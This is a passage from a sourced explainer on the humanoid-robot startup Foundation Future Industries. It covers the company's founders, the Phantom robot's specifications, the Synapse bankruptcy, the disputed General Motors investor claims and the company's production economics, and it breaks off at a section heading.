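# Foundation Future Industries: its founders, its factory and military robots, and its ties to the Trump family

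## The company, its founders and its robot

Foundation Future Industries (Foundation) is an American robotics company that builds a humanoid robot called the Phantom and offers it to factories and armed forces. Its headquarters are in San Francisco's SoMa district, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions as Employees Wait* that the company had roughly 80 employees in late 2026. Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, is an investor and holds the title of chief strategy adviser.

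The staff has about doubled since 2025. That year the chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told the technology interview programme theCUBE that Foundation had close to 40 people, with engineers and production workers in San Francisco and an artificial intelligence (AI) research team mostly in Munich. Foundation also has an office in Covington, Georgia, according to a Chinese report by 刘 (2026), *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人*.

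Pathak says he started the company because of a shortage of workers. He told theCUBE that falling birth rates will leave fewer people to make things for a population that lives longer, and that any building work in space would need robots anyway. He wants a very large fleet of robots that customers can summon on demand, like taxis. Factories, warehouses and defence come first because the tasks there repeat, the customers place large orders, and the robots can collect the data they need for messier places such as homes.

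### Three founders, and a date in spring 2024

Pathak previously ran Synapse, a financial technology firm that filed for bankruptcy in 2024. Mike LeBlanc served 14 years in the Marine Corps, co-founded the security-robot maker Cobalt Robotics, and was Foundation's president until November 2026. The third founder is Arjun Sethi. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes him as chief executive of Tribe Capital, the investment firm that led Foundation's $11 million first funding round, but 刘 calls him Tribe's former chief executive.

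Many reports leave Sethi out. Maxwell writes of "the two founders", and the published abstract of *March of the Machines*, a *TIME* article by Campbell (2026), names only LeBlanc and Pathak. Leaving him out hides the fact that Foundation's first lead investor was a firm run by one of its own founders.

The company was founded in the spring of 2024, most probably in April. The best and earliest evidence is PYMNTS's *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?*, published in June 2024, when the start-up had just come to public notice. It put the company's age at about two months. The Next Web also gives April 2024, while 刘 gives May. Sacra's *Foundation*, a profile for investors, gives only the year.

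NeuronFeed's directory entry, *Foundation Robotics*, dates the company's founding to May 2023, a year earlier than the other sources do. That date is hard to reconcile with Pathak's description of Foundation in a 2025 interview as "about a 13-month-old company", which implies a founding between about December 2023 and November 2024. The directory may have meant May 2024.

No incorporation record has surfaced to settle the month the company was founded. Keenable's *21 registry questions, zero closed* (2026), a machine-generated search report covering several robotics firms, found no original registration for any of them and listed the Delaware documents as available only for a fee. Even a filing might not show exactly when the project began, since founders often start work before they register a company.

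In June 2024 the firm was called Foundation Robotics Labs. By July 2025 it was using its present name, which appears in a promotional interview with Pathak, Haute Living's *Foundation Future Industries At The Vanguard Of 2025-Era Robotics* (2025). Press coverage treats this as one company under two names, which is the natural reading because the founders are the same. Keenable nevertheless listed Foundation Robotics Labs Inc. and Foundation Future Industries, Inc. as separate legal entities because it had no document connecting them.

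### Why build a robot in human shape

A humanoid robot has two arms and two legs and is roughly the size of a person. A typical industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor, and engineers lay out the production line around it. Stairs, door handles, workbenches and hand tools are designed for human bodies, so a humanoid could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the site. Foundation makes this case in its company profile, EtherCAT Technology Group's *Foundation Future Industries*, where it promises machines that move through human spaces "without requiring infrastructure reconfiguration".

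Foundation's first production model was a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, which it placed in a car factory. Pathak told theCUBE that the company then switched to legs for speed. In a cramped work cell, a wheeled robot has to reverse and drive forward to change direction, whereas a legged one can turn on the spot and finish each task sooner. He added that the robots did not have to cover long distances, which is what wheels do well. He said in the same interview that he planned to retire almost all the wheeled units by the end of 2025.

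This argument is narrower than the one about stairs and doors, and it holds only where walking is reliable. A two-legged machine must balance constantly and can fall. The Next Web points out that the ground robots in military use move on wheels, tracks or four legs, because such machines are simple, cheap and expendable.

### The Phantom MK-1

The Phantom MK-1 is the first generation of the robot to have legs. Most published descriptions say it is 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs about 176 pounds (80 kg) and can carry 44 pounds (20 kg). It walks at 1.7 metres per second (just under 4 miles an hour), a brisk pace for a human.

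The figures do not all agree, even in the company's own material. Foundation's specification page gives the height as 5 feet 11 inches and lists two payloads, 88 pounds (40 kg) and 20 kg (44 pounds). 刘 reports 40 kg as the load for both arms combined, which would reconcile the two numbers if 20 kg is the limit for one arm. This reading is at least physically plausible, because the listed shoulder torque of 119 newton-metres is roughly what it takes to hold 20 kg at 60 cm from the joint, ignoring the weight of the arm. Still, 44 pounds is the safer figure for what the robot can carry, and eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026) lists it among the machine's limitations.

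Counts of the robot's joints also differ, apparently because some cover only the upper body. Foundation lists 29 "degrees of freedom", the independent ways in which a machine's joints can move, while The Next Web counts 19 in the upper body alone. A vendor's listing, Robozaps' *Phantom MK1*, gives 19 without mentioning the upper body. It also lists six cameras, where The Next Web has eight. The robot navigates mainly by camera, and The Next Web notes that it has no lidar, the laser scanner that many mobile robots use to measure distance.

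Foundation makes most of its engineering claims about the actuators, the units of motor and gearbox that move the joints. They use a cycloidal gear, in which the motor spins an off-centre bearing that pushes a lobed disc around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc has fewer lobes than the ring has pins, so it turns backwards slightly with each turn of the motor. This converts fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation, and several lobes share the load. Foundation gives a peak torque of 160 newton-metres and says that less than 1 newton-metre of torque applied from outside can turn the joint backwards. A joint that yields this easily is safer near people because it is gentler in a collision, and it lets the controller estimate contact forces from the motor. Foundation advertises torque control without separate sensors. Pathak also argued to theCUBE that low friction means less wear.

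Reporters who saw the robot described more modest abilities. A demonstration at *Newsweek*'s offices showed "there is still a ways to go", according to the text above Miller's (2025) article, *Ultimate Warrior?*. In June 2026 the BBC watched an MK-1 handle children's blocks, walk and withstand pushes, according to humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*. The BBC's account, which Hiru News reprinted as *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, also reported that the robot had no battery, no protection against dust or water and no proper wrists, that its hands were weak and clumsy, and that it could not get up after a fall.

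Some of this conflicts with other descriptions. Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) places batteries in the robot's upper torso, and Foundation publishes a torque figure for the wrist. The units may well have differed. eWeek reports a short battery life, while the BBC found no battery at all, and by either account the robot was not ready for a full day outdoors.

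### What it does alone and what a person does

Teleoperation means controlling a robot from a distance. The Phantom's operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's body with a controller in each hand. In *Humanoid robots going to war?*, the reporter tried this at Foundation's premises and made the robot dance.

Foundation describes the MK-1's autonomy differently for factory and military work. Pathak told theCUBE that the company does not station a hidden teleoperator behind its factory robots and intends them to be autonomous from the start. He said the longest they had run without human intervention was about two hours, and the goal was a six-hour shift. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the military robots will not be autonomous and a human operator will decide whether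 to fire.

According to The Next Web, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) turns an instruction into a series of movements, while a person supervises and can take over. The two company statements can both be true of such a system, since a robot may walk and lift by itself while a person decides whether to shoot. Calling the Phantom "autonomous" therefore means little without specifying the task.

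### The MK-2

Foundation unveiled its second-generation robot, the MK-2, on 18 November 2026. *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026) gives its height as 183 cm, its weight as about 88 kg and its maximum load as 90 kg, with four to six hours of work per charge. The robot is rated IP67, which means it is dustproof and survives brief immersion in shallow water. In a press release of 7 December, Foundation gave nearly the same numbers in American units (6 feet, about 195 pounds, a sustained load of 200 pounds) and called the MK-2 the world's strongest humanoid for its size.

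By Foundation's own figures, the robot can carry slightly more than its own weight, and about four and a half times the load usually quoted for the MK-1. That is well above what the company had led people to expect. In June 2026 eWeek reported that Pathak had promised twice the old payload, or about 88 pounds, while The Next Web gave a target of 175 pounds. The load a robot can hold while standing may differ a good deal from the load it can carry across a building site.

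Before the launch, The Next Web listed other changes that address complaints about the MK-1: waterproofing, larger batteries, electronics combined into fewer units to reduce the risk of short circuits, and a cast body that is quicker and cheaper to make. Pathak says the simpler design has halved the cost of parts and materials, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). The company also planned to run the robot on processors from the American chipmaker AMD, as 刘 reported in July.

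The status of the control software, Cortex II, is unclear. InternetUA reports that Foundation presented it together with the robot, but two weeks later the company described it as what "comes next". According to InternetUA, the company says 60 demonstrations by a person can be enough to teach Cortex II a single operation. Teaching by demonstration is a change of emphasis for Foundation. In 2025 Pathak contrasted the company with rivals that train robots to imitate human movements, saying that Foundation's own model reasons about the physics of objects.

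According to InternetUA, early production of the MK-2 will start at the beginning of 2027, so the launch does not mean that the robot is on sale in any quantity.

### One machine for two markets

Foundation Future Industries plans to sell its robots for both civilian and military purposes, which makes them "dual-use" products, like satellite navigation or lorries. eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027* reports that some Phantoms would go to warehouses and others to the US military, and in its December release the company says it designed the MK-2 "for heavy industry and defense". Electronics360 is therefore wrong to describe the MK-1 as a robot designed exclusively for warfare.

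Factory and military work overlap in carrying and fetching. A robot that can lift a crate from a pallet can lift an ammunition box, and practice in a factory could improve both skills. The overlap is weaker for scouting a building under fire, where the ground is unknown and nobody can halt the work when something goes wrong. The military business also began partly outside the company, as Foundation acquired some of its defence research contracts by buying another firm, Boardwalk Robotics, in 2024.

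As of December 2026, Foundation is short of cash. Maxwell reports that it has missed several paydays, still owes some employees back wages and has sought emergency financing. Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November. Each accuses the other of misusing company money, and LeBlanc has sued Pathak and the company.

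## What the founders brought with them and told early investors

The dispute between Pathak and LeBlanc follows an earlier quarrel over money at a company Pathak ran. He spent about ten years at Synapse Financial Technologies, a go-between for banks and finance apps. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024, the same month he and his partners started Foundation. Two months later, General Motors (GM) publicly denied what Foundation had been telling investors about GM.

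### What Synapse did

Pathak founded Synapse in 2014 with Bryan Keltner, another University of Memphis alumnus. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) report in *The spectacular Synapse collapse* that it raised $50 million, including $33 million in a 2019 round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Pathak told them the company was once worth more than $2 billion. They thought it had likely been worth at least $1 billion.

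Many finance apps offer savings accounts without holding a bank licence. A licensed bank keeps the customers' money, and Synapse connected the bank to the app. Much of the money sat in pooled "for benefit of" accounts, which combine many people's deposits into one balance. The bank could see the total, and Synapse's ledger was supposed to show how much belonged to each person.

Suppose a pooled account contains $90,000 while the ledger shows customer balances totaling $100,000. Either the ledger is wrong or $10,000 is missing, and the bank cannot tell whose money it is. If it pays everyone who asks in full, the last customers get nothing. Deposit insurance does not help, because it covers bank failures and Synapse was not a bank. The apps had nevertheless advertised federal deposit insurance.

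### How the records came apart

*CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout* (Mikula, 2025) cites a November 2022 email exchange in which finance staff at Synapse and at Evolve Bank & Trust, its main partner bank, were already discussing differences of hundreds of millions of dollars between the two sets of records.

In 2023 Victor Medeiros, a senior director in Synapse's finance department, found a smaller and clearer gap. Synapse had kept some of the interest it owed to customers, leaving their accounts more than $3 million short, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in PYMNTS's *Synapse Collapse Reportedly Target of Criminal Grand Jury Probe*. The advisory firm Kroll checked the books and confirmed the estimate. Synapse's board demanded that the company replace the money immediately, but the company said it could not afford to.

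Pathak then wrote to Evolve in September 2023 that Synapse may have "incorrectly received" $3.25 million from customer accounts, which is probably the same gap. That amount is a small fraction of even the lowest estimate of what later went missing, so it cannot explain the collapse. But the message shows that Synapse's management knew of a shortage on its own side months before the bankruptcy.

The letter was part of a larger dispute, which Schwartz and Garfinkle reconstruct from court filings and correspondence. Synapse had found a discrepancy of about $13 million at Evolve and accused the bank of paying itself fees out of customers' money. Evolve declared Synapse in breach of contract and withheld more than $40 million in payments. At the same time, Synapse's biggest client, the business-banking company Mercury, decided to move more than $3 billion in deposits out of Synapse and work with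 Evolve directly. Pathak says Mercury made up about 35% of Synapse's business at the time. Within days he laid off 40% of the staff.

The remaining apps needed a new place for their customers' deposits. Some moved to a programme run by a subsidiary, Synapse Brokerage, which spread the money across other banks while Evolve kept processing payments. Evolve Bank & Trust (2024) maintains that it transferred the balances on Synapse's instructions. One employee told Schwartz and Garfinkle that the search for new banks was "the most haphazardly put-together thing I've ever seen".

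Synapse filed under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer. It hoped to sell itself to the payments firm TabaPay for $9.7 million. That sale failed in May 2024 because Synapse and Evolve could not settle their dispute over customer funds, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*. TabaPay's president gave Schwartz and Garfinkle a slightly different reason, saying the firm had been willing to help cover the gap until it learned its size.

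The court removed Synapse's managers from decision-making that month, citing "gross" mismanagement, and appointed Jelena McWilliams as trustee. She had chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures bank deposits. By mid-June more than 100,000 people had been locked out of a combined $265 million for over a month, according to a CNBC story carried by NECN. One of them had put $280,000 from the sale of her house into the savings app Yotta, and learned in November that she would get back $500.

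Most of the $265 million that customers could not reach was still in the banks. McWilliams put the shortfall at $85 million in June 2024, and soon afterwards at $65 million to $96 million, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gives $60 million to $90 million in its case summary, *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*. Mikula points to early court filings that show a smaller gap of $46 million, with the banks holding $219 million against the $265 million owed. These estimates have never converged, which is unsurprising because the missing information is the ledger itself.

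### Pathak blames the bank

Pathak attributes the shortfall to Evolve's technology, as Banking Dive reported, and to fees the bank took from customer accounts. He also alleged in a court filing that Evolve transferred nearly $50 million too much when Mercury left Synapse. If so, the transfer included money belonging to other apps' customers. He says the total shortfall at Evolve is about $92 million.

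Evolve calls this account "simply not true". It argues that tracking individual balances was Synapse's most basic duty, and that the ledgers it received showed balances changing from day to day without any money moving. Mercury says it investigated the alleged overpayment and found no evidence of it.

Pathak's figure has some support. *Evolve’s President of Open Banking Division Heads for the Exit* (Mikula, 2025) reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, also found a $92 million gap between Synapse's ledger and the money at a bank that appears to be Evolve. But because the comparison relies on Synapse's own ledger, it doesn't show whose books were wrong. FINRA also alleges that Synapse changed the ledger to assign $85 million of Yotta customers' money to Evolve instead of the other banks. If that is true, Synapse's bookkeeping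 is part of the reason the gap appears at Evolve.

At a creditors' hearing in June 2024, Pathak indicated that Synapse may have mixed customers' money, the apps' money and its own operating funds in accounts at Evolve, PYMNTS reported that week.

Evolve's records had problems too. In early 2024 the bank's auditor asked Synapse to confirm its balances, and Synapse's general counsel replied that Evolve's list included 113 accounts Synapse had not opened and wrongly omitted 29 others. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Arkansas's banking regulator took enforcement action against Evolve over its anti-money-laundering controls and its supervision of outside partners.

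Both companies probably kept poor records, but only Synapse, where Pathak was chief executive, had agreed to track which customer owned what. Former employees told Schwartz and Garfinkle that the accounting was careless and that Pathak ignored warnings. He declined to comment on those criticisms but said he would not have run the company differently.

### What regulators and courts have done since

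A federal grand jury in New York has been investigating Synapse since at least October 2024. Prosecutors subpoenaed Medeiros, whom nobody has accused of wrongdoing. Pathak said in March 2025 that prosecutors had not contacted him, and he does not appear to have faced criminal charges as of December 2026.

The civil case that came closest to an official verdict began in August 2025, when the CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records of where customers' money was. The case ended in a one-dollar fine because Synapse's estate had nothing to pay with, and a penalty of any size lets the bureau compensate victims from a fund of other offenders' fines.

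The U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2025) binds Synapse and does not name Pathak as a defendant. McWilliams agreed to it on Synapse's behalf without admitting or denying the allegations, and the court did not try the facts. The court therefore did not find Pathak responsible for the missing money. The order does find that the alleged conduct harmed customers, so the one-dollar fine does not mean the harm was trivial.

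FINRA expelled Synapse Brokerage in June 2025, according to Banking Dive, and then brought disciplinary charges against two of the subsidiary's former officers, neither of them Pathak. The charges include opening accounts and moving customers' money without adequate permission, according to American Banker's *FINRA has charged Synapse Brokerage leaders with misconduct*. One of the officers denies the allegations.

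The bankruptcy judge dismissed the Synapse case in late 2025 and allowed McWilliams to destroy the remaining records to protect customers' privacy (American Banker, *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims*). A full reconstruction of the accounts is now less likely. The CFPB set aside $46 million for victims around the same time (American Banker, *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*). In May 2026, two years after the freeze, the CFPB had still not opened the claims process, according to California's financial regulator, the DFPI (*Notice to California Yotta Technologies Inc. Customers*, 2026). The DFPI fined Yotta $1 million for deceiving customers about the risk to their money (Banking Dive).

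The private lawsuits have not settled who was at fault. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed Yotta's fraud suit against Evolve because it could not proceed in federal court without the defunct Synapse as a party. Yotta may refile in state court, according to *Evolve Bank Freed From Fintech Yotta's Fraud Suit, For Now* (Ruscoe, 2026). *Failed Fintech Synapse Is Sued Over Missing Customer Funds* (Keely, 2026) reported a proposed class action in March against Synapse, its brokerage and former executives. Customers were also still suing partner banks in Colorado in May, according to Law360's case page, *Margul et al v. Evolve Bank & Trust et al*. In July one of those banks, Lineage, accepted a consent order, a negotiated settlement with its regulator, according to *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (PYMNTS, 2026).

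### What each founder supplied

Pathak had experience raising money and running a technology company through fast growth. But he sought investors for Foundation when the Synapse affair was at its height. CNBC still called him Synapse's chief executive when it reported on Foundation in June 2024.

LeBlanc was the only one of the three founders to come from a robotics firm. At Cobalt Robotics he had worked on selling security robots to do a job that people usually do. His 14 years in the Marine Corps gave Foundation what The Next Web calls its "military credibility". It is unclear how many orders his contacts produced, because Foundation acquired some of its defence contracts when it bought Boardwalk Robotics.

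Sethi supplied the money through Tribe Capital. The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2024 that Tribe had committed $10 million, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. A lead investor normally reassures others because an outsider has examined the business and agreed on a price. Sethi was on both sides of this deal, so Tribe's investment is weaker evidence of quality than the same sum from a firm with no such tie, though Tribe may well have done careful checks.

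### The General Motors claims

In June 2024, Foundation was seeking the last $1 million of an $11 million round. A fundraising document went out to an email group of about 1,500 start-up executives and investors. CNBC obtained it, and someone with direct knowledge of Tribe confirmed the document's contents. The table compares the document's statements about GM with the carmaker's replies, as NECN reported them.

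| Foundation's investor document | GM's reply |
|---|---|
| GM has committed to invest | It has never invested and has no plans to |
| GM will be the first customer, with a targeted order of $300 million | It has no agreement to order robots |
| GM lets Foundation collect data in its factories, and a team is at its Mexican plant this week | It has not allowed any data collection |

GM acknowledged a few meetings with Foundation's executives, but its spokesman said it had never had "an agreement of any kind with the company" and that any claims to the contrary were "fabricated".

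LeBlanc had every interest in defending the document, but he told CNBC that GM was right and that he was embarrassed such material existed. He defended the engineering instead, calling it "really incredible". His response makes it hard to argue that GM was just playing down early talks with a start-up whose chief executive was in the news for a bankruptcy. Pathak did not respond to CNBC, and Tribe and Sethi declined to comment.

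The reported figures also suggest that any investment by GM would have been small. If Foundation had found $10 million of its $11 million, and Tribe alone had committed $10 million, then none of the money already pledged came from GM. This assumes that The Information's figure is exact, which it may not be.

Nobody has publicly established who wrote the document or whether the author knew the statements were untrue. An early-stage founder may mistake a friendly meeting for a promise, which could explain the claim about the investment and perhaps the one about the order. It is a less plausible explanation for the claim that a team was working in a particular country in a particular week.

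Some later accounts overstate what the document claimed. The Next Web writes that Foundation claimed GM had "placed" a $300 million order, but CNBC described the order as "targeted". Foundation was stating an aim, though it also claimed a customer relationship that did not exist.

### The funding that followed

Pathak announced in August 2024 that Foundation had raised the full $11 million despite the episode. Todd Baker of Columbia University told American Banker it was "incredible" that venture capitalists would back Pathak while Synapse's customers were still without their money. Michele Alt, a partner at the advisory firm Klaros Group, thought he was unlikely to be found personally liable for Synapse's debts. He could still face legal sanctions if it emerged that he had committed fraud or broken any laws while at Synapse. Dave Mayo, a longtime critic of companies like Synapse, was not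 surprised by the funding and said the banks might share the blame.

Sacra reports a further investment in the first quarter of 2025 that brought total funding to about $21 million, so the new money came to roughly $10 million. It does not name the investors or give a valuation. It puts the funding of Figure AI, a rival humanoid maker, at $1.5 billion.

Foundation reportedly also aimed to raise $100 million at a $1 billion valuation during this period. Neither Sacra nor The Next Web lists that round among the money raised, and in 2026 The Next Web still put the total at roughly $21 million. That total may be out of date and miss smaller investments, but it is unlikely to miss $100 million. The $1 billion valuation is therefore best read as an asking price.

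The same caution applies to the higher valuations of 2026, when Foundation sought $500 million at more than $3 billion. Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, calls it "a $3.4 billion robot weapons company", but no completed round at that price has been confirmed. Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026) reports that the company was struggling to close a new round in November. Citing CNBC, it also reports that Pathak borrowed $4.6 million from Foundation in 2024, more than two-fifths of what the company announced raising that August.

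### How far to trust later claims

The GM episode should lower confidence in what Foundation says about its customers, orders and backers. In a 2024 document, the company described a partnership with GM in detail, and both GM and one of the founders contradicted it. Foundation's later statements may still be true, but a claimed contract or deployment needs confirmation from the other party or from a public record. According to the summary of Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), federal records and experts dispute the company's claims about battlefield deployments and Pentagon contracts. Focal News is a small local outlet, so each of those disputes needs to be checked.

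Synapse is less direct evidence. It mainly raises a serious concern about how a company under Pathak keeps its accounts and handles other people's money, although no court has found him liable. It has little bearing on the robots' engineering, and anyone with a robot and a set of weights can test the strength of its arm. Reporters have seen the Phantom walk and handle objects, though they found it less capable than the company's description suggested.

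A production target can't be proved false on the day a company announces it, so judging one means checking whether Foundation has the money, factory and buyers to meet it. It also means checking whether the company is presenting sales it hopes for as agreed ones, as it did with GM.

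## The factory business and the production targets

Foundation planned to rent out its factory robots rather than sell them. Under this model, called robots-as-a-service, customers pay a yearly fee for each robot. They avoid a large purchase, but Foundation has to pay to build the robots before the rent comes in.

Pathak wanted Foundation's humanoids to fill factory jobs that people keep quitting. In an interview with Asplund, *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, he said that he and a co-founder had toured many factories before starting the company, and that some employers lost their whole workforce every one to two years. He argued that a humanoid could replace the next worker to leave, without the 12 to 18 months of rebuilding that conventional automation can require.

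### Rent, price and cost

In July 2026, Pathak told the Reuters reporter Jain that customers lease an industrial robot for about $100,000 a year and that the government pays $300,000 to buy a robot for moving materials or reconnaissance.

The Next Web gives a third figure, a "unit cost" of $150,000, which could mean what Foundation spends on a robot or what a buyer pays for one. It is more likely the purchase price, because the article mentions the lease as an alternative and later contrasts a humanoid that "costs $150,000" with cheaper military machines. The article does not give a source for the number.

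Pathak says Foundation has halved the cost of parts for the MK-2, but he gives no starting figure, so his claim doesn't show what the parts cost now. The company's long-term goal is less than $20,000 per robot, according to humanoid.guide.

### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

If it costs Foundation $150,000 to put one robot to work, rent of $100,000 a year would cover that in 18 months, not counting repairs, supervision and interest. If it costs $20,000, the rent would cover it in less than three months.

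Foundation charges a flat yearly rent, so it earns the same amount from a robot that stands idle half the day, until the customer cancels or demands a discount. Koetsier's December 2025 *Forbes* column, *Startup Plans To Build 50,000 By End Of 2027*, puts the cost of a warehouse or production-line worker at around $40,000 a year. At that wage, a robot has to replace two and a half workers to cover its rent. The table assumes that customers will pay the full rent if the robot saves them at least that much in wages, and otherwise no more than it saves.

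| Work per day | Wages saved per year | Rent per year | Months to recover $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shifts | $120,000 | $100,000 | 18 |
| Two shifts | $80,000 | $80,000 | 22.5 |
| One shift | $40,000 | $40,000 | 45 |
| Half a shift | $20,000 | $20,000 | 90 |

A robot that does half a shift of useful work would take ninety months, or seven and a half years, to pay for itself. Pathak hopes the robots will last six to eight years, so this would be most or all of a robot's working life. The table also assumes that the robot works as fast and as well as a person, which Koetsier noted no humanoid maker had yet achieved.

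The cost of supervision could wipe out the margin. Pathak told Asplund that 10,000 robots would need 30,000 remote operators if each robot had its own operator on each of three shifts. At $40,000 each, three operators would cost $120,000 a year, more than the robot's rent. If one person could watch ten robots, supervision would cost $12,000 per robot a year, and the payback time would rise only to about 20 months.

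Foundation therefore needs its robots to work alone most of the time. Pathak also said in that interview that a person behind the scenes should step in when a robot makes a mistake, to keep the production line running. So when he told theCUBE that the robots had no hidden teleoperator, he probably meant that nobody steers them routinely.

Published estimates of the customer's savings are higher than those in the table. Koetsier's column gives $166,000 per robot per year at nearly full use, or about $90,000 after allowing for downtime and human overseers. eWeek attributes these estimates to Foundation, but Koetsier presents them as his own. Saving $166,000 after paying $100,000 in rent implies that the robot replaces $266,000 of labour. That is enough to pay more than six workers $40,000 each, but Koetsier writes that a robot could do the work of three to five. His calculation may also include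 taxes and benefits.

### The 24,000 cars

Foundation says its MK-1 robots helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025. Jain and 刘 both rely on the company for this number, and neither quotes a carmaker confirming it.

Pathak has not named the plant. He told theCUBE in 2025 that Foundation had about three customers, whose names he kept confidential. One was a car manufacturer that already had robots at work. The other two made consumer goods, and he hoped to send them robots later that year.

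In a late November 2025 interview, which Koetsier published as *Terminator?*, Pathak said Foundation had two robots at a car plant, both in one production cell, and was preparing to ship another 10 to 15 "soon".

Their task, which Pathak calls "cladding", is simple. A part comes down a conveyor belt. The robot picks it up, labels it, checks it for faults and places it in a rack. When the rack is full, someone takes it to final assembly.

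Two robots could plausibly have handled parts for 24,000 cars this way. Foundation planned its first deliveries for April and May 2025. If the robots worked around the clock, five days a week, from May to the end of December, they had about 4,200 hours, or ten and a half minutes per car. A single labelled part per car would be enough to support the claim, so the number is weak evidence of how much work the robots did. The hours worked, the parts handled and the number of human interventions would be far more informative.

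Some of the credit probably belongs to the older wheeled model, which was still the one at the plant when Pathak spoke to theCUBE.

Pathak told Koetsier that a robot was working three full shifts every day, though a few months earlier the longest run without human help had been about two hours. Both can be true if people were on hand to correct the robot. It walked little and drew its power from a cable, because it only had to move around a small area, so its record at the plant is no guide to battery life.

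If the carmaker was paying the advertised rate, its two robots would bring in $200,000 a year. Pathak told Koetsier that Foundation needed about five big deals rather than fifty, and that demand was so strong it would hardly have to spend on sales and marketing. To bring in $1 billion a year from five customers at that rate, Foundation would have to place 2,000 robots with each, a thousand times as many as it then had at the car plant.

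### Targets and output

Foundation's production targets have changed several times.

| Date | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, theCUBE | 100 to 150 | 10,000 to 20,000 | about ten times as many |
| November 2025, Koetsier | more than 40 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| November 2026, Antipov | | | a few hundred at first, several thousand by year-end |
| Reported output | no published count | fewer than 200 | |

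The last target is for the MK-2 and comes from *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики. В США готовят массовое производство человекоподобных роботов* (Antipov, 2026). Many reports give a figure of 50,000 robots by the end of 2027, which is the sum of the targets for 2026 and 2027.

Going from 40 robots to 10,000 is a 250-fold increase. The Next Web describes this as a rise over two years, but Foundation planned to do it in one year and then quadruple production the next. Pathak warned Koetsier that the plan was "exceptionally hard" and that there was a "non-zero chance" of carrying it out, though later in the conversation he called it a "decent shot".

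He also said Foundation would build a couple of hundred robots in the first quarter of 2026, perhaps a thousand in the second, and about 5,000 in the third and fourth. The total would pass 10,000 only if Foundation built 5,000 in each of those last two quarters.

The company reportedly built fewer than 200 robots in 2026, which is less than 2% of the 10,000 target and roughly what Pathak had planned for the first quarter alone. Maxwell reports that this unaudited figure comes from an unnamed person at the company who spoke to NBC Bay Area. It fits a firm of about 80 people that assembles robots mostly by hand. Some of the robots built may never have reached a paying customer.

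Pathak had chosen manual assembly. He told Koetsier that Tesla had shown the danger of automating a production line too early, and that Foundation's head of manufacturing had learned this as a manufacturing director there. He also said that a humanoid doesn't need the huge machines of a car plant or as many precision machines as an iPhone. Manual assembly is a sensible way to build the first few hundred robots, but building thousands this way would take many more workers.

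After the plan for 2026 fell through, Pathak was still aiming for at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, according to Ratopati's *Foundation Robotics Develops 'Phantom' Humanoid Robot for Military and Civilian Use*. By November 2026, the target for 2027 was several thousand robots.

### The money 10,000 robots would need

At $150,000 each, 10,000 robots would cost $1.5 billion. Foundation is known to have raised roughly $21 million, which would pay for 140 robots if it spent the money on nothing else. If $150,000 is a selling price, building a robot could cost much less. Even at the long-term goal of $20,000 each, 10,000 robots would cost $200 million, almost ten times the amount Foundation is known to have raised.

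Renting makes the gap harder to close than selling would. If Foundation built the 10,000 robots evenly over a year at $150,000 each, and every robot began earning rent the month after it was built, the company would have spent $1.5 billion and collected about $460 million by the end of the year. It would need financing for the remaining $1 billion or so. Sacra lists this need for money before revenue arrives among the company's main risks.

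A lender might finance the robots if large, creditworthy customers had signed long leases. Selling to governments would also help, since one sale at $300,000 brings in as much as three years of rent. Foundation turned to defence in 2025, according to Focal News, and this may be part of the reason.

Pathak argued that too much money was the greater danger. He reminded Asplund that Tesla had raised $100 million before delivering its first Roadster, while Fisker and Canoo had raised far more and failed. He said he would be prouder of getting robots to customers and expanding on less than $100 million than of raising $2 billion and then failing. Such discipline can help a company design a good robot cheaply, but $100 million would not cover a large rental fleet. Spread over 10,000 robots, it is $10,000 each, half of even the long-term cost goal.

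In November 2026, the South Korean conglomerate Base Group was preparing to invest $150 million in Foundation, according to Reuters' *S. Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026). Base Group said only that it was considering an investment. At $150,000 per robot, $150 million would cover 1,000 robots, with nothing left for wages or a factory.

### The planned factories

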